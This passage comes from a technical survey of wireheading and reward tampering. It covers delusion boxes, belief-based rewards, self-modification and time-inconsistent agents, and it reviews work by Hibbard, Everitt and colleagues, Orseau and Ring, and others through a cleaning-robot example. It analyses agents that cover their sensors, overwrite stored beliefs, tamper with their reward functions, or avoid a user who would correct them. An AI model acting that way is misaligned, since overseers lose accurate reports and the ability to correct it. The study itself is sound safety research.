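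Under this approach, a diagram or a list of states and actions is no longer enough to identify tampering. Someone also has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and what the designers intended.

Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, defines wireheading without specifying in advance where the reward machinery is. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards its goal, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that was meant to measure the goal and no longer does. Armstrong's example is an AI that has to raise the air pressure. It would be wireheading if it took control of the world's barometers, or built a small dome around each one and pumped in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a terrible way to reach the goal, but not wireheading, because it would raise the pressure of the whole atmosphere rather than just the air around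 the barometers. If the domes grew until they merged into one around the planet, wireheading would gradually turn into something else, so the definition has to allow for borderline cases.

Researchers still use "wireheading" in different ways. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for tampering with the reward signal. It also argues that an agent can tamper with the reward function's input whenever the function cannot see the whole state of the world, even if the agent is outside that world. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as one kind of reward hacking, which means getting reward in unintended ways. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, cites Majha and colleagues but classifies the tampering in the experiments using the 2021 categories.

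### Is there any other kind of misalignment?

Whether wireheading and specification gaming cover all misalignment, as Majha and colleagues conjecture, depends on what misalignment means. They take the idea from Everitt and Hutter, who define it as a quantity:

$$\text{misalignment} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|u_{\text{designer}} - u_{\text{agent}}|\,\big]$$

This is the expected gap between the designers' utility and the agent's utility, given how the agent behaves. Both utilities are first rescaled to the same average and spread. Everitt and Hutter prove that the designers' expected utility is at least the agent's expected utility minus this gap. A capable agent with a small gap is therefore sure to be useful, while a large gap removes the guarantee. The definition doesn't limit what can cause the gap, so the conjecture needs a separate argument.

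For a narrow class of agents, the conjecture is nearly true by definition. Suppose an agent maximises its reward, its designers fixed the reward function before it started, and it gets high reward without doing the task. Either it altered the machinery that produces the reward, which is wireheading, or the machinery is intact and rewarded the wrong thing, which is specification gaming. In the body of their paper, Majha and colleagues limit the claim to agents with a preprogrammed reward function.

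Outside that class, an agent that learns from rewards may end up pursuing something other than reward. Suppose a robot has learned to sweep carpets because all the dirt in its training rooms was on them. In a room with a clean carpet and a dirty floor, it sweeps the carpet and gets −1 every minute. It has not altered its reward machinery or found a flaw in its reward function, and its reward is not high. Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their analysis. *Embedded Agency* describes a related danger, in which an agent creates a sub-agent to pursue part of its goal, such as making money, and the sub-agent pursues that part at the expense of the rest.

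Accidental changes are another gap. Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-improving AI that changes its reward function by mistake, in a subtle but harmful way. The agent did not make this change to get more reward, so it is not the kind of wireheading that mainly interests Majha and colleagues, which is a rational choice for the agent. Everitt and Hutter's model also allows the agent's actions or the state of the world to alter its policy, which none of the six points covers.

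The two categories also overlap. Everitt and colleagues describe tampering with the reward function's input as a kind of gaming, because false information fools the function. By their account, a robot that covers its lens is both tampering with the input and gaming the function. The conjecture is therefore best understood as a claim about reward maximisers with fixed reward functions, and even for them the two categories are not cleanly separate.

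### Agents that are entirely part of the world

The six-point model leaves several things outside the world. It assumes that something unspecified runs the agent's program, that nothing can interfere with the agent's policy, and that what counts as an action or an observation is fixed. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes these assumptions in two stages.

The first stage extends the model behind their survival agent. The world can now rewrite the agent's memory as well as its code, but a computer outside the world still runs the code. Even at this stage, no agent is best in all worlds, because for any agent there is a world that checks the agent's code and always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

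In the second stage, the world also runs the agent, so the agent gets only as much computing time as the world provides. The agent is now just the contents of some part of the world, π<sub>t</sub>, which change from one step to the next. Its value is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here ρ is the probability that the world produces the contents π<sub>t</sub> after the earlier ones, γ<sub>t</sub> sets how much step *t* counts, and *u* is the utility of everything so far. AIXI's formula has a "max" at every step, where the agent chooses an action, but this formula has none because the agent's actions are part of what the world computes. The programmers make the only choice before the start, when they pick the initial program with the highest value, up to some maximum length.

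Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules about their neighbours. The agent begins as a square block of cells, and one pattern inside it is its "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial program would have to find ways to avoid them. The heart may also drift away from the original block, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may soon disappear.

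In such a world, the six points no longer have fixed locations. There is no separate reward signal for the agent to overwrite, and the agent need not contain its utility function *u*. But the choice of *u* can bring back a version of the problem. If *u* depends only on the agent's own cells and is high when they record a clean room, the best program may simply write that record. Orseau and Ring allow *u* to depend on the entire world instead, and then a false record would not help. The programmers would then need to know enough about the world to predict which initial program leads to clean rooms.

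Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", meaning the universe we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that their framework offers no way to work out ρ, because it assumes nothing about how the agent observes the world. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied an agent that treats its future selves as ordinary parts of the environment. They showed in a model based on formal logic that a naive version of such an agent can reason its way into postponing an important task forever.

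Wyeth and Hutter make a much smaller change to AIXI. Their "joint AIXI" looks for programs that explain its own actions as well as its observations and rewards, all as one sequence.

Even this can break AIXI's ability to learn. In one very simple world, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. The probability it gives to the true series of rewards falls towards zero, while ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number. No computer program could generate these action sequences, and the proof assumes that an adversary picks them. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

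The probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, since the sequence might end. Rescaling them to add up to 1 partly fixes the problem. The agent then learns every deterministic world, whatever actions it takes, as long as the world keeps responding. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to worlds with chance events. Meulemans and colleagues note that joint AIXI was meant to illustrate the failures of this approach, not to be a good design. Wyeth and Hutter prefer "reflective AIXI", which can reason about agents like itself but still needs unlimited computing power.

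*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) starts instead from a fully embedded agent and asks when the usual picture of an agent and its environment is still correct. It models the agent as a small machine inside a world like the Game of Life, and proves that the machine faces an ordinary POMDP if its inputs are the only part of its surroundings that can affect its internal state. A robot that can open its own case and edit its memory does not meet this condition, unless the modeller counts the edit as another input.

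## Reward computed from a learned model of the world

Hibbard responded to the delusion box by treating the robot's picture as evidence about the room and scoring the room instead of the picture. He illustrates this with his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges from this belief that they are reasonably happy. If he watches a film, he will see things that are not happening, but he knows the film is make-believe, so it does not change his view of the dogs.

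### From a history to a utility

An agent of this kind works out its utility in two steps. It starts by looking for the program that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations:

$$\lambda(h) := \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that program *q* would produce the observations in *h*, given the agent's actions. The prior probability ρ(*q*) is higher for shorter programs, as in AIXI. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 would produce the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

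The chosen program has internal states, such as whether the room is dirty, that the agent may not observe directly. Several different series of internal states could lie behind the same history. The agent gives each series *z* a utility and takes the average, weighted by probability:

$$u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_{q}(h,z), \qquad q = \lambda(h)$$

Suppose the cleaning robot's utility is 0 for a clean room and −1 for a dirty one. After one pass of the brush and a "no dirt" report, it believes with probability 0.87 that the room is clean, so its expected utility is −0.13. If it covers its lens instead of cleaning, the probability stays at 0.2 and the expected utility at −0.8.

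The history has to include the agent's actions, because otherwise the agent could not account for having covered its own lens.

### First example: guessing a hidden bit

Hibbard tests the idea on a world that consists of three bits, *s*, *r* and *v*, which change at every step:

- *v* takes the previous value of *r*;
- *r* takes the previous value of *s*;
- *s* becomes 1 if the previous values of *r* and *v* differed and 0 if they were equal, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value.

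The agent sees *s* and *v* but never *r*. At each step it guesses *r*, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if wrong. It also has a delusion box, which is a switch. While the switch is on, the agent sees two bits of its own choosing instead of *s* and *v*. It cannot change the actual bits *s*, *v* and *r*.

During a training period, the agent only learns how this world works. The pair of bits it sees usually repeats every seven steps. Two bits have only four combinations, too few to represent a cycle of seven, so the world must contain at least one more bit. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off, the cycle has usually moved on by the right number of steps, so something other than the observations must record its position. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 candidate sets of rules, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He argues, without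 a full proof, that after a long enough training period the agent is very likely to learn them.

For an agent that has learned the right model, Hibbard proves that it will leave the switch off. Its expected utility at each step is the probability that its guess is right. With the switch off, the agent can always guess correctly, because *r* is just the previous value of *s*, which it has already seen. (*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* puts the success rate at 0.99, but under these rules the noise can only mislead an agent that has missed a value of *s*.)

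If the agent turns the switch on for a single step, it must infer the missing *s* from older values, and its next guess is right with probability 0.99. If it leaves the switch on, the errors build up. The paper does not give the later figures, but they follow from the rules. The agent would be right about 95% of the time at the tenth blind step and 66% at the hundredth, with accuracy continuing to fall towards 50%, the rate for random guessing.

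### Second example: predicting a visible bit

In the other example, the agent can see the bit that matters but has to predict its next value. The bit keeps its value for four steps, and then the world picks a new value at random. An agent that watches the bit can predict it with certainty for three steps out of four and has an even chance on the remaining one, so its average utility is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

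If the agent leaves its delusion box on, it never sees the new values, and its average falls to 0.5.

The average of 0.875 depends on the agent seeing the current value before it predicts the next one. In the paper's general framework, the agent acts before it observes at each step. That order would lower the average to 0.75, which is still above 0.5.

The agent only needs to observe the value once every four steps, just after it may have changed. It already knows the value for the other three steps, so using the box then would not lower its score. Hibbard's utility function removes the gain from false observations but does not penalise them, so the agent makes true observations only when they improve its score.

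### What the examples leave open

Hibbard gives a general reason why such agents will not delude themselves, which is that to get more utility they "need to sharpen the probabilities" in the formula, and this requires them to keep observing. This is true in both examples, because both agents get their utility from correct guesses. The cleaning robot, however, gets utility from a clean room. Becoming more certain about the dirt helps it only if it then cleans better, so its incentive to observe is weaker than Hibbard's explanation suggests.

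Hibbard acknowledges several limits. The paper gives two examples but doesn't prove a result for a broad class of agents. If the world is deterministic and the agent has learned an accurate model of it, further observations have no value. Hibbard replies in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can ever predict it perfectly. But the things an agent cares about may still be predictable enough. Once the robot has cleaned a locked and empty room, it can be nearly certain that the room will stay clean. It would then lose little by covering its lens, though it would also gain nothing.

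The designers also have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the agent may find nothing in the model that matches their description. No known algorithm finds the best program in general. Hibbard proposes searching a finite set of programs or using existing learning methods for simpler kinds of model. Either approach makes the utility computable but only approximately right.

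Any error in the model carries over into the utility. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but argues that agents with bad models have more basic problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He also says he does not become a drug addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. That argument concerns changes to an agent's motives, not to its senses. The 2012 paper has a separate proof that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not change its own utility function.

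A utility function based on a model can still favour self-delusion if it refers to the wrong part of the model. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter limit the claim that such functions avoid self-delusion to those that depend only on the "inner state", which excludes whatever the agent does to its own senses. A good model of the room also includes the camera and its picture. If the designers' description of the goal happened to match "the picture shows no dirt" in the model, the robot would cover its lens even though it understood accurately what it was doing. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his utility functions differ in spirit from theirs, but Everitt and Hutter think a similar argument applies to both.

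In the book's version, the agent scores every future it imagines with the model it has when it makes the plan, so it cannot raise its score by seeking evidence for a model that would score those futures higher. But it also plans as if its current model were certainly true, so its utility gives it no reason to test that model. To make the agent test its model, Hibbard gives it a separate training utility, which applies during an initial period and can later alternate with the main one. The book also raises the problem that each improvement to the model changes the utility function, so an agent that maximises the current version might try to prevent improvements.

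### Looking cannot be expected to bring good news

Hibbard's formula averages over possible states, but a belief-based reward does not have to. In the model Majha and colleagues use, the reward can be any function of the belief state. The shape of that function can give the agent a reason to seek or avoid observations, even if the agent updates perfectly by Bayes' rule and cannot edit its beliefs.

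Before it looks, a perfect Bayesian cannot expect the evidence to move its belief in one particular direction. For any hypothesis *H* and any evidence *E* that may or may not turn up,

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

The left side is the agent's present belief, and the right side is the average of the beliefs it might have after looking. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If an agent thinks it will probably find weak evidence for a claim, it must also think there is a small chance of finding strong evidence against it.

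For example, after one pass of the brush but before checking its camera, the cleaning robot believes with probability 0.40 that the room is dirty. The camera will report "no dirt" with probability 0.62, which would lower this belief to 0.13, and dirt with probability 0.38, which would raise it to 0.84. The robot's average belief after looking is 0.62 × 0.13 + 0.38 × 0.84 = 0.40, the same as before.

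The rule fixes the average of the later beliefs but not how far apart they are. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that for any spread of later beliefs with that average, some source of evidence produces it. A robot that can decide where to look, and how closely, therefore has some control over how much its belief will vary.

### How the shape of the reward affects looking

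Let *R*(*b*) be the reward for having belief *b*, and let *b′* be the belief after looking. Suppose that looking is free and does not affect anything the robot does later. Then

- if *R* is linear, the expected value of *R*(*b′*) equals *R*(*b*), so looking makes no difference;
- if *R* is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards like a bowl, the expected value of *R*(*b′*) is at least *R*(*b*), so looking can only help;
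- if *R* is concave, which means that its graph curves downwards like a dome, the expected value of *R*(*b′*) is at most *R*(*b*), so looking can only hurt.

The table applies this to the cleaning robot when it believes with probability *p* = 0.4 that the room is dirty. Each row computes the penalty from *p* in a different way, and the reward is minus the penalty. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers.

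| Penalty | Shape of the reward | Expected penalty without looking | Expected penalty after a perfect look |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Linear | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| √*p* | Convex | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| *p*² | Concave | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 1 if *p* is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | A step | 0 | 0.40 |

All four penalties are 0 when the robot is certain that the room is clean and 1 when it is certain that the room is dirty. A perfect look always makes the robot certain, with a 0.4 chance that it finds the room dirty, so the expected penalty after looking is 0.40 in every row. The rows differ only in the penalty the robot receives if it stays uncertain.

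In the last row, the robot receives no penalty as long as it does not look. If it looked with its ordinary camera, it would get a report of dirt with probability 0.38. That report would raise its belief above the threshold, so the expected penalty would be 0.38, only slightly less than with a perfect camera. The robot would therefore prefer to keep its lens covered. It would not be deceiving itself, because 0.4 is the correct belief for a robot that has not looked.

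The same robot would have an incentive to look if it were more pessimistic. At a probability of 0.6, it would receive the full penalty of 1 without looking, while a perfectly accurate look would reduce the expected penalty to 0.6.

Designers could introduce such a threshold by accident, for example by having the robot report the more likely state of the room, "clean" or "dirty", and computing the reward from that report. With two possible states, this produces the step in the table. Hibbard's formula avoids the threshold by scoring both states and averaging the scores, which makes the reward linear in the robot's probabilities.

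### When the robot can act on what it sees

Even with a linear reward, the robot is not indifferent to looking if what it sees can change what it does next. The philosopher Brian Skyrms compares choosing an act now with choosing it after a free experiment. An agent that chooses now gets the expected utility of the act that is best on average. If it waits, it can choose the best act for each result, so its expected utility is at least as high.

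For example, suppose cleaning always works, and the robot loses 0.3 units of reward when it cleans and 1 unit when it leaves a room dirty. With a 0.4 chance of dirt, a robot that has to decide without looking should clean, and it loses 0.3. If it can look first, it cleans only when the room is dirty, and its expected loss falls to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

The agents in Hibbard's examples have the same kind of reason to look. If the agent gives probability *p* to the hidden bit being 1, its best guess is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. This probability is lowest at *p* = 0.5 and rises linearly to 1 as *p* approaches 0 or 1, so it is convex in *p*, even though the utility of any particular guess is linear. Looking is valuable because the agent can choose its guess afterwards.

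This benefit may be too small to offset a badly shaped reward function. Under the threshold penalty, a robot that neither looks nor cleans still incurs no penalty. A robot that looks, and cleans when it finds dirt, incurs an average penalty of 0.12, even if cleaning removes the penalty at once. The second robot therefore scores worse even though it does the task better.

### Blurring the lens by the right amount

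There is sometimes a better way to exploit a threshold than covering the lens. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who will convict if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to run but must report the result honestly. An investigation that always reveals the truth leads to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty and in three-sevenths of cases where the defendant is innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, although she is rational and knows how the investigation works.

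A robot that can adjust its own camera could fill both roles. (This example is again an illustration, not a result from the paper.) Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.8 that the room is dirty and faces the threshold penalty. Its penalty is 1 if it doesn't look, and 0.8 on average if it looks with a perfect camera. But suppose it smears the lens so that the camera reports "no dirt" every time the room is clean and slightly less than a quarter of the time when the room is dirty. The robot will then get a "no dirt" report almost 40% of the time, and each one will lower its belief in dirt to just under 0.5. This reduces its expected penalty to just over 0.6.

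The robot has an exact model of how blurred its lens is and uses Bayes' rule to account for the blur correctly. It therefore doesn't mistake the blurred picture for a clear one, but it can still prefer the blurred picture.

### Paying an agent for certainty

Researchers in robotics and planning use belief-based rewards for a different purpose, to make an agent gather information. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) lets the reward be a function of the belief state. The extension is meant for tasks such as surveillance and exploration, where the designers want the agent to find things out but do not know in advance what it should do with the results. In an ordinary POMDP, the reward for a belief is the average of the rewards for the possible states, so it is linear in the belief.

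Araya-López and colleagues concentrate on convex rewards, because these pay the most when the agent is nearly certain. One of their examples is negative entropy, a standard measure of information:

$$R(b) = \log_2 |S| + \sum_{s} b(s)\,\log_2 b(s)$$

Here |*S*| is the number of possible states. For a room that is either clean or dirty, the reward is 0 when both states are equally likely, about 0.03 when the probability of dirt is 0.4, and 1 when the robot is certain. They prove that if the reward is convex, the long-term value of a belief is convex too, as it is in an ordinary POMDP. This lets existing planning algorithms handle such rewards with small changes.

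Like the knowledge-seeker, a robot with this reward would have no reason to clean. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) explains that in pure information-gathering tasks, the agent does not prefer one state to another as long as it knows which one it is in. If the agent can also change the world, it might make the world easier to know. For example, the cleaning robot could empty its dust bag onto the floor to become certain that the floor is dirty.

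*No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) uses a mixed reward, which adds an information term with an adjustable weight to the expected reward for the state. With a small weight, the cleaning robot would still work toward a clean room, but it would now prefer to look even when looking served no other purpose. With a large weight, it might spend its time inspecting the floor instead of cleaning it.

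### Evidence from people who avoid information

Economists have studied whether concave rewards for beliefs could explain why people refuse free information. In standard economic theory, information is valuable only because it leads to better decisions, so nobody should avoid it except for strategic reasons. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews evidence that people do avoid it. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning the result of a test for one type of herpes virus, and 16% did so for a second type, which most participants considered more serious. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never returned for the result, and 23% of these said they were afraid of it.

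Golman and colleagues write that people should generally avoid information that has no practical use if their utility depends directly on their beliefs and is concave. They also describe a model by Botond Kőszegi, similar to the threshold penalty, in which people sort themselves into broad categories such as healthy or ill. Someone whose evidence barely places them in the better category has little to gain from more information and may lose their place.

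People avoid information much less than concavity predicts, and in one experiment they paid for information that could not affect their decision. According to *Information Greenhouse* (2024), people also tend to prefer early news when they are optimistic and late news when they are pessimistic. The robot with the threshold penalty shows the opposite pattern, looking only when it is pessimistic. Both patterns are compatible with the same rule for updating beliefs, because the preference comes from the shape of the utility function.

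People can also avoid information in ways that a perfect Bayesian cannot. Golman and colleagues include biased interpretation and forgetting among these, so a person can look at the evidence and still keep the more pleasant belief.

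## Agents that can rewrite their own beliefs

Hibbard's agents can influence their beliefs only by choosing what to observe. The robot that Majha and colleagues describe can directly edit the stored belief or replace the routine that updates it. If its reward depends on the belief, either change appears to give it full reward even when the room is dirty.

Whether the robot gains anything by rewriting its beliefs depends on how it compares plans. To choose an action, it has to score beliefs it does not hold yet, and "reward the robot for its beliefs" can then mean two things.

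### Two ways to score the same plan

Suppose the robot's reward is the probability it gives to the room being clean, which is now 0.2. It has time for one action. Cleaning makes a dirty room clean with probability 0.9 and leaves a clean room clean, so afterwards the room is clean with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. Overwriting its stored belief sets the probability it gives to 1 but doesn't change the room.

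The robot can score an action by the number it predicts will be in memory afterward, or by the probability, under its current model, that the room will be clean afterward.

| Action | Scored by the belief it will later hold | Scored by its present model of the room |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clean | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Overwrite the belief | 1 | 0.2 |

The robot overwrites its belief under the first rule and cleans under the second. It knows the same facts in both cases, including that overwriting would put a 1 in memory and leave the dirt on the floor. Under the second rule, the 1 in memory has no effect on the score.

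Better cleaning would not rescue the first rule. If cleaning always worked, it would score 1 and only tie with overwriting.

Under the second rule, current-model evaluation, the agent scores possible futures with its current reward function and world model. It needs both, because a robot that applied its current reward function to the belief it expected to find in memory would still give overwriting a score of 1. The rule also removes the gain from replacing the update routine, because the robot uses its current routine to interpret the pictures it expects to see.

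Majha and colleagues were unsure whether exact Bayesian updating would leave the robot any reason to alter its beliefs. In this example, the updating can be exact under either scoring rule, because Bayes' rule determines what the robot should believe after a picture but not which belief it should use to score a plan.

### Where the rule comes from

Current-model evaluation began as a way to protect an agent's goals. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) requires a proof of improvement even for changes to the machine's own utility function, so the machine must prove that a new function is better according to the old one.

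The machine would still use a delusion box because the test protects the function but not the information the function uses. In Schmidhuber's standard example, utility is the expected sum of future reward inputs, which are part of the machine's own storage. One of his sample axioms adds 3 to the total whenever two particular bits are both 1, and he assumes that only external inputs can change those bits. He also notes that in some "uninteresting" environments, the best course is to repeat one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible. The machine might then delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

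In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a related agent that maximises a utility function of its whole history of actions and observations instead of a reward signal. He also described a version that is unsure which utility function is right. According to the essay *value learners and wireheading*, this version considers every possible future history and weights each candidate utility function by its probability given that history. The weights can change as the agent learns, but it evaluates every plan with the same rule for updating them.

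In a 2017 essay, *Stable Pointers to Value*, Demski likened the difference between the two kinds of agent to that between using a word and mentioning it. Suppose a box computes utility. A reinforcement learner tries to maximise whatever the box will output, so it gains by tampering with the box. Dewey's agent judges possible futures with the box as it is now, which assigns no extra utility to futures where the box has been tampered with. Demski called preventing this tampering the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when designers cannot put the goal in a box and have to refer to something outside it, such as what a person wants. The agent might then change the person.

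Hibbard turned the argument for preserving goals into a formal result, his Proposition 4. His agent chooses an action and also the policy that it will follow next. If policy π responds to history *h* with action *a′* and successor π′, its value is

$$v(\pi,h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi',ha')$$

Here *u* is the utility function, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The same *u* scores every successor, whatever that successor would prefer. According to the proposition, the best policy always chooses itself as its successor.

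The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy had a strictly higher value than keeping the original. Then switching would also have a higher value after at least one of the possible next observations. But the original policy would then choose the best available action and successor, so no other policy could do better.

Hibbard assumes that the discount γ is constant, that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. The last assumption is a serious restriction for a partially embedded robot. Under it, the robot can rewrite itself through the official channel, but nothing in the room, including the robot's own arm, can reach the chip that holds its program.

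Proposition 4 also does not cover changes to the agent's model of the world. Hibbard explains that an agent cannot use a forecast to judge whether a new model is more accurate, because it would have to make the forecast with the old model. It has to judge models by how well they explain its past. The proposition therefore shows that the agent will not alter its utility function to make self-delusion attractive, but not that it will leave its beliefs unchanged.

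### What happens under three scoring rules

In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues dropped the assumption about strict improvement. Without it, Hibbard's argument shows only that at least one best policy leaves itself unchanged, and other best policies might change themselves. The paper compares three rules for agents that can make any change to their policy or utility function at any time.

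| Rule | Utility function that scores the future | Policy assumed to choose later actions | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one the agent will have then | Either the present or the future one | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The one the agent will have then | Accepts only harmless changes |

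The hedonistic agent can switch to a utility function that returns 1 for everything. If utilities range from 0 to 1, the discounted total is then 1/(1 − γ), or 10 for γ = 0.9. No plan can score higher, so the switch is optimal whatever the agent does in the world. The same argument applies to the robot that scores plans by its future beliefs.

The ignorant agent assumes it will go on choosing actions as it does now. It therefore gives the same score to two plans that differ only in what they do to the agent, so it has no reason either to damage its own program or to avoid damaging it.

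Like the chess program that would keep its utility function, the realistic agent meets both conditions of the theorem about harmless changes. If a successor would act worse after some observation that could occur, adopting it would lower the value of the plan, so the agent would not choose it. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent can reach, so a successor could still be one that would behave badly in a situation that never arises.

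These theorems hold the agent's beliefs fixed, so they do not directly cover the overwritten memory. However, a false belief changes how the robot will respond to its next picture, and one can treat that as a change of policy. A realistic robot would then reject the edit, since a robot convinced that the room was clean would stop cleaning it. This extension works only if the robot scores the future with the model it had before the edit and understands what the edit will do. The theorems assume such understanding, and Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to study agents that have to learn what their changes to themselves will do.

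### Planning for a change of mind, or ignoring it

The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues applies causal diagrams to agents whose reward function may change while they run, either because a user corrects it or because the agent tampers with it. Let *S<sub>t</sub>* be the state of the world at step *t*, and Θ<sub>t</sub> the reward function in place at that step. Planning at step *k*, a standard agent maximises the first of these sums, and an agent that uses its current reward function maximises the second:

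$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

In the first sum, the agent can raise its score by changing Θ<sub>t</sub>. Claim 1 of the paper is therefore that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have a reason to tamper with its reward function. It has no such reason if the function already gives every state the maximum reward.

In the second sum, Θ<sub>k</sub> is settled before the agent chooses, so the agent can't change it. But the agent may now pursue different goals at different times. A robot whose reward function favours a clean hall today and a clean kitchen tomorrow might sweep the hall's dirt into the kitchen and then sweep it back. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, and they distinguish two kinds of agent by how each plans for it.

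A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) predicts that its later selves will follow whatever reward function they have then. The 2016 paper called this the realistic agent. It plans backwards from the last step, because its best action now depends on what each possible later self would do. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all the later actions itself, using its present reward function, so it can compare complete policies without the backward calculation. The ignorant agent in the 2016 paper makes the same forecast, and the paper presented that forecast as a fault.

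According to Claim 2, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it, while according to Claim 3, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it. In the gridworld with the mistaken reward for rocks, the TI-considering agent would avoid the user who could correct the reward, and the TI-ignoring agent would let the user correct it.

These claims depend on assumptions about which arrows are missing from the diagram. Claim 2 needs all three of the following, and Claim 3 needs the first and the last:

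- *Private*: the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect it. An agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.
- *Uninformative*: the reward function contains no information about how the world will develop. This fails if, for example, a user's reaction to a change would tell the agent something useful. A TI-considering agent might make the change just to see the reaction.
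- *State-based*: the reward for a step depends on the state of the world at that step, not on which reward function is in place then. A bonus for running the newest approved version of the reward function would break this condition, because the agent could gain by altering the version number.

The second failure does not matter for a TI-ignoring agent that assumes its later selves will not observe their reward functions. Everitt and colleagues expect that many real systems will not fully meet the assumptions, and recommend judging each case separately.

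### The same argument applied to beliefs

With a belief-based reward, changing the predictive model can change the agent's goals even if the reward function stays the same. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that both assign 90% probability to state 1 and 10% to state 2. One stores this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the room is clean in state 1 and dirty in state 2, and a higher first number earns the robot more reward. If engineers replaced the first model with the second, the same reward function would reward the robot for believing the room is dirty.

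According to Claim 8, a TI-considering agent with a belief-based reward may have a reason to preserve its predictive model, because this ensures that its later selves pursue the same goal. It could also accept a new model if someone adjusted the reward function to match. According to Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its future predictive model. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and the model is private. Claim 9 also requires the designers to make the agent assume that its later selves will not treat their models as evidence about the world.

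Claim 8 is weaker than Claim 2 because it identifies preservation as one possible motive without ruling out others. Claim 9 does rule out a motive, and it is the main formal support for using belief-based rewards in an agent that can alter its own update routine. The argument comes from a causal diagram, and Everitt and colleagues leave building and testing practical algorithms based on this principle to later work.

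Even with Claim 9, the reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent could look for beliefs that the function misinterprets.

Both claims concern the update routine, which is the sixth of Majha and colleagues' points. Whether the agent would overwrite the fifth, the stored belief itself, depends on how programmers implement the planner. The pseudo-code in the 2021 paper uses a predictive model to forecast future belief states and adds up the rewards for those states. A programmer could write a planner that starts from the present belief and applies the present update routine to each imagined action and observation. Overwriting the memory would then score 0.2, as in the second column of the table. Alternatively, the forecasts could come from a model that had learned to predict the contents of the robot's memory. That model would correctly predict a 1 after overwriting,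 so the planner would choose to overwrite. To prevent this, the planner has to compute the imagined beliefs itself instead of predicting what the memory will contain.

### When other people can read the beliefs

The privacy assumption could easily fail in practice. Suppose the robot's owner checks its stored belief every evening and cleans the room personally if the belief is "dirty". The owner cleans better than the robot and succeeds with probability 0.95. (This example is an illustration, not one from the papers.)

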